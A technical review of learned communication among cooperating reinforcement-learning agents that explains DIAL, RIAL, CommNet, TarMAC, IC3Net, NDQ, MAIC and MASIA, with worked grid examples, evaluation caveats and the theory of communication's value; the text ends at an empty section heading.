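# Learned communication between cooperating agents: when it raises returns and what it costs in training

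## What is learned communication, and what is it compared with?

Learned communication is message passing between agents in which training, not a designer, determines what the messages mean. It is part of multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents (robots, game units, pieces of software) act in one environment and learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Early research on cooperating agents used ready-made message formats, often in the style of symbolic logic, according to *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026), a review of 29 papers. In 2016 researchers began to train deep neural networks that produce the messages as well as the actions. It isn't obvious that this helps, since the agents have to work out a language while they are still learning the task.

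*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) introduces a minimal version of the problem. Two agents and two goals are placed on random cells of a square grid, and the team succeeds when each agent stands on a different goal. At every step, an agent stays put or moves one cell. It knows its own coordinates but sees its teammate or a goal only within two cells. So one agent may see a goal that the other has not found, or both may walk to the same goal. Sending a single bit per step could help. For example, 0 might come to mean "I am taking the first goal" and 1 "I am taking the second". The agents are not given this convention, so they would have to learn it from the reward, and they may fail to.

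### The formal model

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from nine components. On the grid they are:

- $\mathbb{I}$, the set of agents. Here there are two.
- $\mathbb{S}$, the set of states, with a probability distribution over starting states. A state lists the positions of both agents and both goals.
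- $\mathbb{A}_i$, the actions open to agent $i$: stay, up, down, left, right. A joint action $\mathbf{a}$ holds one action per agent.
- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$, the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ turns state $s$ into $s'$. Moves on this grid never fail, so it is always 0 or 1.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, one reward for the whole team: +1 for success, −0.10 when both agents stand on the same goal, and −0.01 for every step.
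- $\mathbb{O}_i$, the observations agent $i$ can receive, and $O$, the probability of each joint observation given the joint action and the new state. The two-cell vision range lives here.
- $\mathcal{H}$, the horizon (200 steps), and $\gamma$, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less (0.99).

The agents are trained to increase the return, the discounted sum of rewards $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ over an episode. Without discounting, a pair that succeeds on its tenth step without a collision collects about 0.90, and a pair that wanders for all 200 steps collects −2.00 or worse.

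One observation rarely tells an agent enough, so its policy works from its history $h_i$, the record of what it has seen and done. Without messages the policy is $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$: a probability for each action, given that agent's own history and nothing else. To add communication, add a set of messages $\mathcal{M}$, let each agent choose a message $m_i$ from its own information, and let the receiver's policy depend on what arrives:

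$$\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i, m_{-i})$$

where $m_{-i}$ stands for the messages from everyone except agent $i$. The sender's rule for choosing messages and the receiver's rule for acting on them together make up the protocol.

Papers differ in when messages arrive and whether they can be lost. On Hill's grid, a message sent at one step reaches the teammate at the next, so the receiver always acts on information that is one step old. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all agents broadcast and then choose their actions within the same step. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) adds an indicator for each link between two agents to allow for messages that never arrive.

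Amato points out that an ordinary Dec-POMDP can already represent communication if the messages are included in the action and observation sets, and any penalty for sending them in the reward. Agents can also signal without a channel, by doing something a teammate can see. A separate channel adds communication actions, which Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) define in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* as actions that other agents observe but that have no direct effect on the environment or the reward. They argue that agents have a reason to use these actions only when there are several agents and each sees only part of the state.

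### Learning without messages

The simplest silent alternative is the independent learner, which learns from its own observations and rewards and treats its teammates as part of the environment. In independent Q-learning, agent $i$ keeps an estimate $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ of the return that follows from taking action $a_i$ after history $h_i$. After each step it works out a target from what it has just experienced,

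$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(h_i', b)$$

and moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$, the learning rate, of the way towards $y$. Here $h_i'$ is the history with the new step added, and $b$ runs over the actions the agent could take next. The teammate appears nowhere in this formula, yet the reward $r$ and the next observation both depend on what the teammate did.

That causes a well-known difficulty called non-stationarity. As Amato explains, agent $i$ is in effect solving a single-agent problem whose hidden state includes the teammates' histories and whose dynamics include their policies. This problem changes because the teammates keep learning. Suppose that early in training agent 2 goes to the upper goal whenever both goals are in view, so agent 1 learns that going to the lower goal brings reward. When agent 2 changes its habit, agent 1's estimates become wrong, even though the grid,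 goals and rewards are the same. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that non-stationarity undermines the framework behind most theoretical analysis of single agents. It also makes old experience misleading, which is why Foerster and colleagues disabled experience replay, the reuse of stored past steps, in their message learners.

Independent learners can still be a strong baseline. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) compared nine algorithms, none designed around a learned message channel, on 25 tasks. Independent Q-learning had the highest return of the nine on one of the StarCraft combat tasks.

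Those runs used parameter sharing, in which one network controls every agent. The agents still behave differently because their observations differ, and because the network usually receives an index for the agent it is currently controlling. Learning speeds up because each agent's experience trains the same weights. Amato counts this as a form of centralised training, since separate agents in the real world could not share a network while they learn. On that reading, the standard versions of IPPO, a popular "independent" algorithm, are not independent.

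Centralised training with decentralised execution means that training may use everyone's information, while afterwards each agent acts on its own information and any messages it receives. Amato remarks that nobody has formally defined the term, and includes under it anything available in training that is missing in execution. Much of the work falls into two families. Value factorisation learns one value for the whole team and splits it up. In VDN, the plainest version, the team's value is a sum:

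$$\mathbf{Q}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

Training fits the sum of the agents' individual values $Q_i$ to the team reward, and each agent then picks the action with the highest value under its own $Q_i$. QMIX replaces the sum with a learned function that never falls when an individual value rises, so each agent's own best choice still matches the team's. Methods with a centralised critic use a separate value estimate, based on the joint information, to evaluate each agent's actions during training, then discard it. In their basic form, both families produce teams that act without communicating.

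### Three comparisons that papers often blur

Wittner's review concludes that methods in which every agent messages every other "consistently outperform non-communicating baselines". These baselines are of two quite different kinds, and comparisons with them are often mixed up with a separate comparison between learned and designed messages.

The first comparison is between agents that exchange messages and independent learners, which is close to Ming Tan's 1993 question of whether cooperating agents outperform independent ones. *Fully Independent Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pina, Artaud and De Silva, 2024) tested independent Q-learners with and without a message network, with and without parameter sharing, and at three sizes of agent network. On a StarCraft task with three allies against five enemies, messages made almost no difference, and enlarging the agent network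 helped as much as adding a channel. In a predator-prey grid, four predators hunt two prey, and the team loses reward when a predator attempts a capture alone. There, the learners without messages never got past negative returns at any network size, while those with messages did.

Varying the network size was a good idea, because a message module adds parameters and a gain could otherwise come simply from a bigger model. The design can show whether a channel, and the other changes that come with it, improves on agents that learn alone, but not whether the agents need the messages once training is over. With shared parameters, the receiver's errors also train the network that writes the messages, so adding a channel also adds some centralised training.

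Hill and colleagues report a starker gap. On a 10 × 10 grid, their learner without communication succeeded in 0.0% of episodes, and the same kind of learner with one learned bit succeeded in 30.8%. The task can be solved without messages, so the 0.0% reflects a failure to learn. Each agent reads its own coordinates, so both could walk the same fixed loop through all 100 cells, stop at the first goal without a teammate on it, and finish in fewer than 100 moves. This would be slow, but it would succeed every time.

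Comparing agents that exchange messages with agents that train centrally without them is the harder test of communication, and for most purposes the more informative one. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, explain that communication lets agents pass information during execution as well as during training. If both teams train with the same central information, any remaining difference in returns should reflect the value of information that arrives while the team is acting.

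Agents that don't communicate can be a strong baseline. In the Papoudakis benchmark, four simulated warehouse robots that sent no messages reached a return of 31.8 with IPPO and 49.4 with MAPPO, whose critic sees the state of the whole environment. With two robots the gap nearly disappeared (20.2 for IPPO and 21.2 for MAPPO). The suggested explanation is that two robots seldom jam in the narrow aisles. A paper that compares its message learner only with IPPO could therefore attribute to messages a gain that a better critic would have produced without them. However, Amato notes that centralised and decentralised critics are equivalent in theory under mild assumptions, and that the centralised one is sometimes worse in practice. Since neither baseline is reliably stronger, there is reason to run both.

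A communicating method and its baseline may differ in more than messages. MARC, a 2026 method, builds on VDN and QMIX, so they are its natural baselines without communication. But MARC also adds an attention module and an extra training objective, in which a network uses past observations and messages to predict each agent's next observation. Such an objective can improve the features a network extracts from its inputs even when agents don't communicate. According to the MARC paper, poorly learned messages may also overload the networks and reduce performance.

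Foerster and colleagues introduced two message learners: RIAL, which treats a message as an extra action, and DIAL, which lets the receiver's error gradient flow back into the sender's network. They compared both with a silent baseline with shared parameters, so on Amato's definition that baseline already had some centralised training. They also scaled all rewards by what a team with access to the true state could achieve. That upper reference is close to what later sections call the full-observation ceiling, the return a team reaches when every agent receives all the team's observations. It helps show how much of the gap to the ceiling a method closes, which may not be clear from a raw score.

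Comparing learned messages with designed ones is separate from comparing communication with silence, since both teams communicate. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) describes a clean comparison in which two agents on a 5 × 5 grid must stand on a treasure cell at the same time. Only the rules of the channel change, from predefined to emergent, while the environment, networks and learning algorithm stay the same. Such an experiment can isolate the benefit or harm of letting training determine what messages mean, but without a silent team it can't show whether a channel is worth having. A silent team is particularly important on this task because every agent's input already contains the treasure's position. If waiting is allowed, a silent pair could go there and wait.

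Hill and colleagues' contrast between "engineered" and "emergent" communication is less clean. Instead of sending a single bit, their engineered agents run a short simulation of their own next moves and compress it into eight symbols, each from a vocabulary of eight. Success rose from 30.8% to 99.9% on the 10 × 10 grid and from 12.2% to 96.5% on a 15 × 15 grid. But nobody assigned meanings to those symbols either, so this is also learned communication, with a structured sender and 24 bits per step instead of one. Capacity alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because training mostly failed to get going when they widened the unstructured channel. The result is better evidence about which learned channel to build than about how learned language compares with designed language.

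### Final return and sample efficiency

All of these comparisons can come out differently depending on when in training they are made. Final return is what a team collects after training, while sample efficiency is how much return a method reaches for a given number of environment steps. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) gives the example of two algorithms that reach the same final return, where the one that needed fewer steps is more sample efficient. Similarly, in 2024 experiments by Pina and colleagues, agents with and without parameter sharing both solved the StarCraft task, but those with it did so much sooner.

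When the learning curves cross, the result of the comparison depends on when training stops. In an invented example, a silent learner climbs steadily to a return of 0.6 by 1 million steps and stays there. A learner with messages makes no progress for 2 million steps, then climbs steadily to 0.9 by 4 million and stays there. It overtakes the silent learner at about 3.3 million steps. Messages would therefore appear to lower returns in an experiment that stopped at 3 million steps, but to raise them by half in one that stopped at 5 million.

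Average return over training doesn't settle which learner is better, because the result depends on how many steps are included. Up to 5 million steps, the average is 0.54 for the silent learner and 0.36 for the communicating one, and the two become equal only at 8 million. A method can have a higher final return but lower sample efficiency in the same run.

Papoudakis and colleagues report both the return at the best evaluation point in training and the average over all 41 evaluation points, which rewards early learning. They gave algorithms that discard experience after each update ten times as many steps as algorithms that store and reuse it. Their justification is reasonable, since steps in a fast simulator take little time. In the warehouse, however, MAPPO's return of 49.4 came from a budget of 40 million steps, while QMIX's 0.3 came from 4 million. That ranking would be hard to use where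 steps are slow or difficult to collect, as with physical robots.

The choice of score also matters. Papoudakis and colleagues found that higher returns in StarCraft don't always bring higher win rates, so a gain from messages on one measure may be smaller on the other. Hill and colleagues report success rates, and infer from high success on a small computing budget that their structured messages are sample efficient. They may well be right, but a success rate at a single stopping point can't show whether a method learns faster or would end up higher anyway. Distinguishing the two requires a curve of return against steps.

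## How do agents learn what to send and how to use it?

A sender's network can improve only if training gives it feedback on whether its messages were useful. In RIAL, one of two learners that Foerster and colleagues built in 2016, this feedback is the reward that follows a message. In DIAL, the other learner, it is the receiver's error gradient (how each weight should change to reduce the error), which returns to the sender through a differentiable channel. Nearly every later method trains the content of its messages through such a channel.

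### A message as an extra action

RIAL, short for reinforced inter-agent learning, gives each agent a recurrent Q-network, whose hidden state carries a summary of the past from step to step. At each step the network receives the agent's observation, the messages that teammates sent one step earlier, and the agent's own previous move and message. It outputs two lists of values, $Q_u$ for the moves and $Q_m$ for the messages. With the grid's five moves and eight possible messages, the two lists have 13 entries in total, while a single list of every move-message combination would have 40.

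The agent takes the best entry from each list, or now and then a random one. The message value then follows the same rule as any other Q-value:

$$Q_m(h_t, m_t) \leftarrow Q_m(h_t, m_t) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma \max_{m'} Q_m(h_{t+1}, m') - Q_m(h_t, m_t)\,\big]$$

(In a neural network, a gradient step on the squared difference does this job.)

This example returns to the two-goal grid, with invented numbers. Agent 1 sees the upper goal and is about to walk to it. Agent 2 stands between the two goals. Agent 1 has $Q_m(0) = 0.20$ and $Q_m(1) = 0.15$, so it would send 0, but this time it explores and sends 1. The step's reward is $-0.01$ and the highest message value at the next step is 0.30, so the target is $-0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.30 = 0.287$. With a learning rate of 0.1, $Q_m(1)$ rises from 0.15 to about 0.164.

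That is all the feedback agent 1 gets. Its update doesn't include what would have happened if it had sent a 0, or whether agent 2 reacted to the 1. Early in training, agent 2 usually hasn't learned to react, so these updates can average out to zero.

Message as action doesn't depend on Q-learning. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, trained a version with policy gradients, as a baseline for their own method. Each agent draws a symbol at random from probabilities that its network outputs, and each receiver gets a record of which symbols the others sent, without who sent them or how often. The update is the standard REINFORCE rule:

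$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p(m_t \mid h_t)\,\big(R_t - b_t\big)$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward collected from step $t$ onwards and $b_t$ is the network's prediction of it. If an episode goes better than predicted, every symbol sent in it becomes more likely, including the ones that made no difference.

### A channel that carries gradients

DIAL, or differentiable inter-agent learning, drops the list of message values. The sender's network outputs a real number $m$ for each bit of the message, next to the usual Q-values for moves. A small unit then converts $m$ into what the teammate receives, and it behaves differently in training and in execution:

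$$\hat m = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(m+\epsilon)}},\quad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2) \quad\text{(training)} \qquad\qquad \hat m = \begin{cases}1 & m > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \quad\text{(execution)}$$

During training, the unit adds random noise to $m$ and uses the logistic function to map the result to a value between 0 and 1. During execution, it outputs 1 if $m$ is above zero and 0 otherwise, so the agent sends only one bit.

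Here is the same moment on the grid, from observation to the teammate's move:

1. Agent 1's observation is $(1, 0)$: upper goal in view, lower goal not in view.
2. Its message weights are $(1.5, -1.5)$, so $m = 1.5$.
3. The noise happens to be $-0.9$. That leaves 0.6, and the logistic function turns it into $\hat m \approx 0.65$.
4. Agent 2 reads $\hat m$ at the next step. Its values are $Q(\text{up}) = 0.5 - 0.4\hat m$ and $Q(\text{down}) = 0.3 + 0.4\hat m$, which gives 0.24 for up and 0.56 for down. It goes down, to the goal that agent 1 isn't taking.

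Without a message ($\hat m = 0$), agent 2 would have gone up and both agents would have reached the same goal. During execution, agent 2 would receive exactly 1, and its values would be 0.1 and 0.7.

If agent 2's target for going down is 0.9, its estimate was too low by 0.34. Agent 2 can reduce the squared error by adjusting its own weights, but a larger $\hat m$ would also have helped. The slope of the error with respect to $\hat m$ is $-2 \times 0.34 \times 0.4 \approx -0.27$. Multiplying by the slope of the logistic function at that point (0.23) gives about $-0.06$ for $m$. Since the first entry of the observation is 1, that is also the slope for agent 1's first message weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves from 1.5 to about 1.506. This change reduces agent 2's error without agent 1 having to try a different message.

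A message can also matter later than the next step, because the teammate may pass the information on. DIAL therefore accumulates a gradient $\mu$ backwards through the episode:

$$\mu_t^{a} = \sum_{b \neq a}\left[\frac{\partial \hat m_{t+1}^{b}}{\partial \hat m_t^{a}}\,\mu_{t+1}^{b} + \frac{\partial (\Delta Q_{t+1}^{b})^2}{\partial \hat m_t^{a}}\right]$$

The last term is the effect of agent $a$'s message on teammate $b$'s error $\Delta Q$ one step later. The term before it is the message's effect through whatever $b$ sends next.

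Foerster and colleagues found the noise essential. Without it, the trained sender in their light-switch riddle produced values near the middle of the range. A receiver can learn to tell 0.55 from 0.65, but it loses that distinction at execution, when both become 1. Noise makes such close values hard to tell apart during training, so the sender learns to use two values far out on either side. The paper's rough estimate is that the usable part of the logistic curve is about 10 units wide and that reliably distinct values should lie six standard deviations apart. At $\sigma = 2$ that is 12 units, which leaves room for at most two values, or one bit. Foerster and colleagues used $\sigma = 2$ by default and 0.5 for a task in which agents communicate a digit one bit at a time. So $\sigma$ needs tuning, and a bad choice could make a workable channel look useless.

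Agents trained with DIAL learned faster than those trained with RIAL on the riddles and digit games in that paper. DIAL also needs fewer outputs for large vocabularies, since it can encode eight messages in three bits instead of eight separate values. However, DIAL agents must pass real numbers and gradients to one another during training, which is easy in a simulator but hard for robots that learn in the field. RIAL without parameter sharing does not require this.

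### Many senders, one receiver

With two agents there is only one incoming message to deal with. With twenty, the receiver has to combine nineteen, and the simplest way is to average them. That is CommNet, the method Sukhbaatar and colleagues proposed. It has no separate message at all: an agent broadcasts its hidden state $h$. For agent $j$ among $J$ agents, one round of communication is

$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j' \neq j} h_{j'}, \qquad h_j^{\text{new}} = \sigma\big(H h_j + C c_j\big)$$

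where $H$ and $C$ are weight matrices that all agents share and $\sigma$ is here a fixed nonlinear function. In their main experiments, agents with simple feedforward networks go through two such rounds within a single time step, and each then draws a move from the resulting probabilities. The moves are trained with REINFORCE. Since every operation between one agent's hidden state and another agent's move is differentiable, the receiver's gradient reaches the senders as it does in DIAL. There is no noise and no cut to bits, so the messages stay real-valued in execution as well.

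Averaging messages works with any number of agents, which is useful when cars enter and leave a road junction, and the matrices stay the same size however large the team becomes. But it discards who sent what. Suppose agent 1's message is $+0.9$, agent 3's is $-0.9$, and only agent 1 is near agent 2. The average is 0, and agent 2 learns nothing from it. Sukhbaatar and colleagues may have seen agents adapt to this. After training on the junction task, many of the communication vectors were close to zero even where the hidden states behind them were not. They suggest that nobody can be understood when everyone talks at once, so agents learn to stay quiet most of the time.

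Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, replaced the average with attention, a learned weighting that depends on both ends of the link. Each sender $i$ broadcasts two vectors, a signature $k_i$ that encodes what sort of agent the message is for, and a value $v_i$ with the content. Each receiver $j$ computes a query $q_j$ from its own hidden state and weighs the messages by how well the signatures match:

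$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_j^{\top} k_i/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}{\sum_{l}\exp\!\big(q_j^{\top} k_l/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}, \qquad c_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji}\, v_i$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the signature. The sum includes the receiver's own message, which helped when an agent had already reached its goal and only needed to stay there.

In the example above, if agent 2's query is $(2, 0)$ and the signatures of agents 1, 2 and 3 are $(1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the weights are 0.67, 0.16 and 0.16. Agent 2's own value is 0, so the incoming message is $0.67 \times 0.9 - 0.16 \times 0.9 \approx 0.46$ instead of 0, which gives agent 2 a signal it can act on.

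TarMAC's signatures, queries and values are trained together by gradient descent, with no labels for which agent should attend to which. Training uses a centralised critic that sees every agent's hidden states and actions. Messages arrive one step after they are sent, as on Hill's grid.

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) classes TarMAC as targeted communication, in which agents choose whom to address, and presents such targeting as a way to avoid unnecessary exchanges. In TarMAC's equations, however, every agent receives every signature and value, and the softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. Attention helps agents pick out the relevant messages, but it doesn't reduce the number sent.

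TarMAC can also run more than one round of communication, with agents updating their hidden states after each round before sending again. On the hard version of the junction task, success was 84.6% with one round and 97.1% with two, and a third brought no further gain. Message length mattered much less on that task, where a message value of one number did almost as well as one of 64 numbers.

### Learning when to send

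The broadcast methods so far send at every step. IC3Net, from Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, adds a gate to CommNet's average. A small network looks at the agent's hidden state and outputs 1 (send) or 0 (stay silent) for the next step:

$$g_j^{t+1} = f^g(h_j^t), \qquad c_j^{t+1} = \frac{1}{J-1}\,C \sum_{j'\neq j} g_{j'}^{t+1}\, h_{j'}^{t+1}$$

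If agent 3 closes its gate in the earlier example and $C$ doesn't change the numbers, agent 2 receives $(0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45$, about the same as with attention.

This method combines the two approaches. Gradients from the receiver train the content of the message. The gate's choice between 0 and 1 is not differentiable, so REINFORCE trains the gate from reward alone, treating its output as a message chosen as an action from a vocabulary of two.

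For a team with one shared goal, IC3Net's gate mattered less than its other change from CommNet, which is to train each agent on its own reward instead of the team average. When predators shared the benefit of catching the prey, they learned to send almost all the time, and Singh and colleagues recommend fixing the gate at 1 in cooperative settings because training is faster that way. They fixed it on the junction task, and IC3Net still succeeded in 89.3% of episodes on the medium version, against 54.3% for CommNet. The fixed gate can't explain that gap. Singh and colleagues attribute it to the individual rewards, which make it clearer whose move caused a collision. A Dec-POMDP has only one reward for the whole team, so IC3Net has this advantage there only if the environment also supplies individual rewards. With a shared reward and an open gate, IC3Net is nearly the same as CommNet.

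A gate could still help when agents need to limit how much they send, or when some listeners are opponents and silence is useful. Das and colleagues point out that soft attention works poorly with opponents because they still receive part of every message. The team therefore combined TarMAC's attention with IC3Net's gate.

### Messages inside value decomposition

The methods above mostly grew out of policy gradients. Other methods add messages to VDN and QMIX, which split a team value into individual ones. Agent $j$'s value $Q_j$ can then depend on incoming messages, the mixing network combines the individual values as before, and the gradient of the team value's error flows through $Q_j$ to the sender. Most of the complexity comes from the further training objectives that designers add to shape the messages.

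NDQ, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization*, aims for agents that act alone most of the time and send only what a particular teammate needs. Agent $i$ writes a separate message for each teammate $j$. An encoder computes a mean $\mu_{ij}$ from $i$'s history and $j$'s index, and the message is a random draw around that mean with variance 1. The loss is

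$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{TD} + \lambda\,\Big[\underbrace{\mathcal{CE}\big(p(A_j \mid \mathbf{T})\,\|\,q_\xi(A_j \mid T_j, m_j^{in})\big)}_{\text{expressiveness}} + \beta\,\underbrace{D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_{ij}, I)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)}_{\text{succinctness}}\Big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{TD}$ is the usual squared error of the team value. In the expressiveness term, an extra network $q_\xi$ predicts agent $j$'s action from $j$'s own history $T_j$ and its incoming messages $m_j^{in}$, while $p$ is the action choice given the histories of the whole team, $\mathbf{T}$. The prediction can be good only if the messages supply the information $j$ was missing. The succinctness term equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\mu_{ij}\rVert^2$, so the penalty grows as a message's mean moves away from zero, which pushes useless messages towards zero. During execution, the sender drops any component whose mean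 is below a threshold, and the receiver fills in a 0. Wang and colleagues used thresholds of 2 and 3 on two small tasks, so a component with a mean of 1.5, as in the DIAL example, would not be sent.

How much agents send depends on $\beta$, the weight on the message penalty. In the simplest demonstration, three sensors stand in a row, and sensor 1 needs to know whether a target has appeared in the far area, which only its teammates can observe. At $\beta = 10^{-3}$, only sensor 3 learned to send that bit. At $10^{-5}$, sensors 2 and 3 both sent it. At 1, the penalty pushed every message component below the sending threshold, so no sensor sent anything. The StarCraft experiments used $10^{-5}$, which had produced redundant messages on the sensor task, so the best setting apparently depends on the task or on what the channel is for.

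NDQ feeds messages into the receiver's network as extra inputs. In 2022 Yuan, Wang and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Incentive Communication via Decentralized Teammate Modeling*, argued that this slows learning, because each agent must now learn what to do for every combination of observation and message. In their method, MAIC, a message is a list with one number per action, and the receiver simply adds it to its own values:

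$$Q_j(\tau_j, \cdot) = Q_j^{loc}(\tau_j, \cdot) + \sum_{i \neq j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_{ij}$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is the list that agent $i$ computes for agent $j$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of agent $i$'s weight that goes to agent $j$. On the grid, agent 2's own values are 0.5 for up and 0.3 for down. Agent 1 sends $(-0.4, +0.4)$, which agent 2 adds to its own values to get 0.1 and 0.7, so it goes down. DIAL's bit leads to the same action in execution, but here agent 2 didn't have to learn what a 1 means.

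Because the message enters by addition, its effect can't depend on anything that only the receiver has seen. If agent 2 has just noticed another agent on the lower goal, the message still pushes agent 2 downwards just as strongly. The sender has to anticipate what the receiver might have seen, so MAIC gives each agent a model of every teammate, a random vector $z_{ij}$ that an encoder computes from $i$'s own history and $j$'s index. A training objective is meant to make $z_{ij}$ informative about $j$'s action.

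As written in the paper, I doubt that the objective guarantees this.

Yuan and colleagues derive the objective as a lower bound on the mutual information between $z_{ij}$ and the action. But the bound is the negative of a divergence, so it is never above zero, and it holds trivially because mutual information is never below zero. A $z_{ij}$ with no information about the teammate would satisfy the objective perfectly. When Yuan and colleagues removed the teammate models, performance fell to about that of QMIX without messages, but this also removed the tailoring of messages to individual teammates, which may have caused the drop.

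A further penalty encourages each sender to concentrate its weights on a few teammates, and agents can cut links whose weight falls below a threshold. As a control, Yuan and colleagues also tested a QMIX network without messages but with about as many parameters as MAIC. It still performed worse than MAIC on two StarCraft maps.

MASIA does its work at the other end of the link. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation*, have every agent broadcast its raw observation, so there is nothing for a sender to learn. An attention network that all agents share compresses the observations into one vector $z$. For each agent, a second network, the focusing network, outputs weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and the agent acts on its own observation together with $w_i \odot z$, the vector with each component scaled by its weight. Two extra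 losses train the compression:

$$\lVert g(z_t) - s_t \rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \hat z_{t+k} - z_{t+k} \rVert^2$$

The first trains a decoder $g$ to reconstruct the true state $s_t$ from $z_t$. The second trains a prediction network to forecast later values of $z$ from the current one and the agents' actions. Both helper networks and the mixing network are used only during training.

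MASIA is a borderline case under the definition of learned communication at the start of this report, because agents learn how to use the messages they receive but the content of those messages is fixed. Every agent gets every other agent's observations, so the team is close to having full observation, but that doesn't make the problem easy. In a small test by Guan and colleagues, plain QMIX learned better policies on the junction task when cars could see one cell around them than when they could see everything. Extra information that an agent can't sort through may slow it down, and MASIA's extra losses are meant to help with the sorting.

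### What each mechanism adds

Each of these methods makes the learner larger and adds decisions for the researcher. The table lists the main ones for a team of $N$ agents.

| Method | Added networks or outputs | Main settings to choose | What travels | Needed in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIAL (2016) | One value per possible message | Number of messages | One symbol per agent | Nothing central, unless agents share parameters |
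| DIAL (2016) | One output per bit | Channel noise, number of bits | Bits (real numbers in training) | Gradients between agents |
| CommNet (2016) | One matrix per round | Rounds, communication range | Hidden state of each agent, every round | Gradients between agents |
| TarMAC (2018) | Signature, value and query outputs; central critic | Vector lengths, rounds | Signature and value of each agent, every round | Gradients; all agents' hidden states and moves |
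| IC3Net (2018) | Gate network | Whether to fix the gate open | Hidden states of agents with open gates | Gradients; individual rewards |
| NDQ (2019) | Message encoder, action predictor | $\lambda$, $\beta$, message length, threshold | A separate short message per pair | Gradients; joint histories; mixing network |
| MAIC (2022) | Teammate models, message generator | Two loss weights, softmax temperature, threshold | One number per action, per pair | Gradients; mixing network |
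| MASIA (2023) | Attention encoder, focusing network, decoder, prediction network | Two loss weights, prediction length | Raw observation of each agent | True state; mixing network |

Communication often adds a modest number of parameters. CommNet's matrix $C$ has 2,500 weights at the hidden size of 50 that Sukhbaatar and colleagues used, regardless of team size. TarMAC's standard sizes are 128 for the hidden state, 16 each for signatures and queries, and 32 for values. If the signature, query and value are each produced by a single linear layer, these layers add about 8,200 weights per agent network, plus the weights needed for a wider input.

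The number of links is a bigger problem. If every agent can send to every other, there are $N(N-1)$ links, or 20 for five agents, 90 for ten and 380 for twenty. Averaging needs one sum, from which each agent subtracts its own part, so computation grows linearly with team size. Attention needs a score for every pair, which Wittner considers a substantial computational burden in both training and execution, and an obstacle to large teams. NDQ and MAIC also run a message network once per pair, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that modelling each teammate may become intractable with hundreds or thousands of agents.

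Learning curves leave out the training steps spent on tuning. Trying three values each for NDQ's $\lambda$, $\beta$ and message length would take 27 configurations. With five random seeds each, and the 20 million steps that Wang and colleagues gave every algorithm on each StarCraft task, that comes to 2.7 billion steps on one task before the final training run begins. They did use one configuration for all six of their StarCraft maps. But a comparison of sample efficiency is biased toward the method with more settings if that method was tuned and the other ran on defaults.

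All eight methods predate 2025 and now serve mostly as reference points. *When to Communicate* (2026) starts from CommNet and IC3Net to build a new rule for when agents should send, and *A Modular Perspective* still uses TarMAC as a standard example of targeting. Yuan and colleagues used NDQ as a baseline for MAIC, and Guan and colleagues used TarMAC and NDQ as baselines for MASIA, in both cases on top of value decomposition. Das and colleagues designed TarMAC's attention for an actor-critic method, so the MASIA comparison tested a QMIX hybrid, and a poor result there is weak evidence about the original TarMAC.

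## When can messages raise the best return a team can reach?

None of these mechanisms can help on a task that silent agents can already solve as well as any team could. How much room there is depends on the task, and the value of communication measures it. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a joint policy $\pi$. Then

$$\Delta = \max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\mathcal M}} J(\pi)\;-\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\varnothing}} J(\pi)$$

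where $\Pi_{\mathcal M}$ contains the joint policies that can use a set of messages $\mathcal M$, and $\Pi_{\varnothing}$ contains those that have no messages. Both terms are best possible returns, so $\Delta$ doesn't depend on how anyone trains the agents.

If messages are free and optional, $\Delta$ can't be negative. A team can follow the best silent policy while every agent sends the same symbol at every step and every receiver ignores it. This earns the same return as the silent policy, so the best policy with messages is at least as good. In CommNet, for instance, the agents can't communicate when the matrix $C$ contains only zeros.

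*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) proves a stronger result. When messages are free, instant and large enough to hold an observation, a team can do no better than to broadcast everything it sees. Agents who have all the observations and know one another's policies can work out what each teammate would have sent under any other protocol, even one that withholds information or lies, and act as they would have acted on those messages. No protocol can therefore beat the best return possible with full observation, and messages can add at most the difference between that return and the best return without communication.

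### Two agents and an exclusive-or

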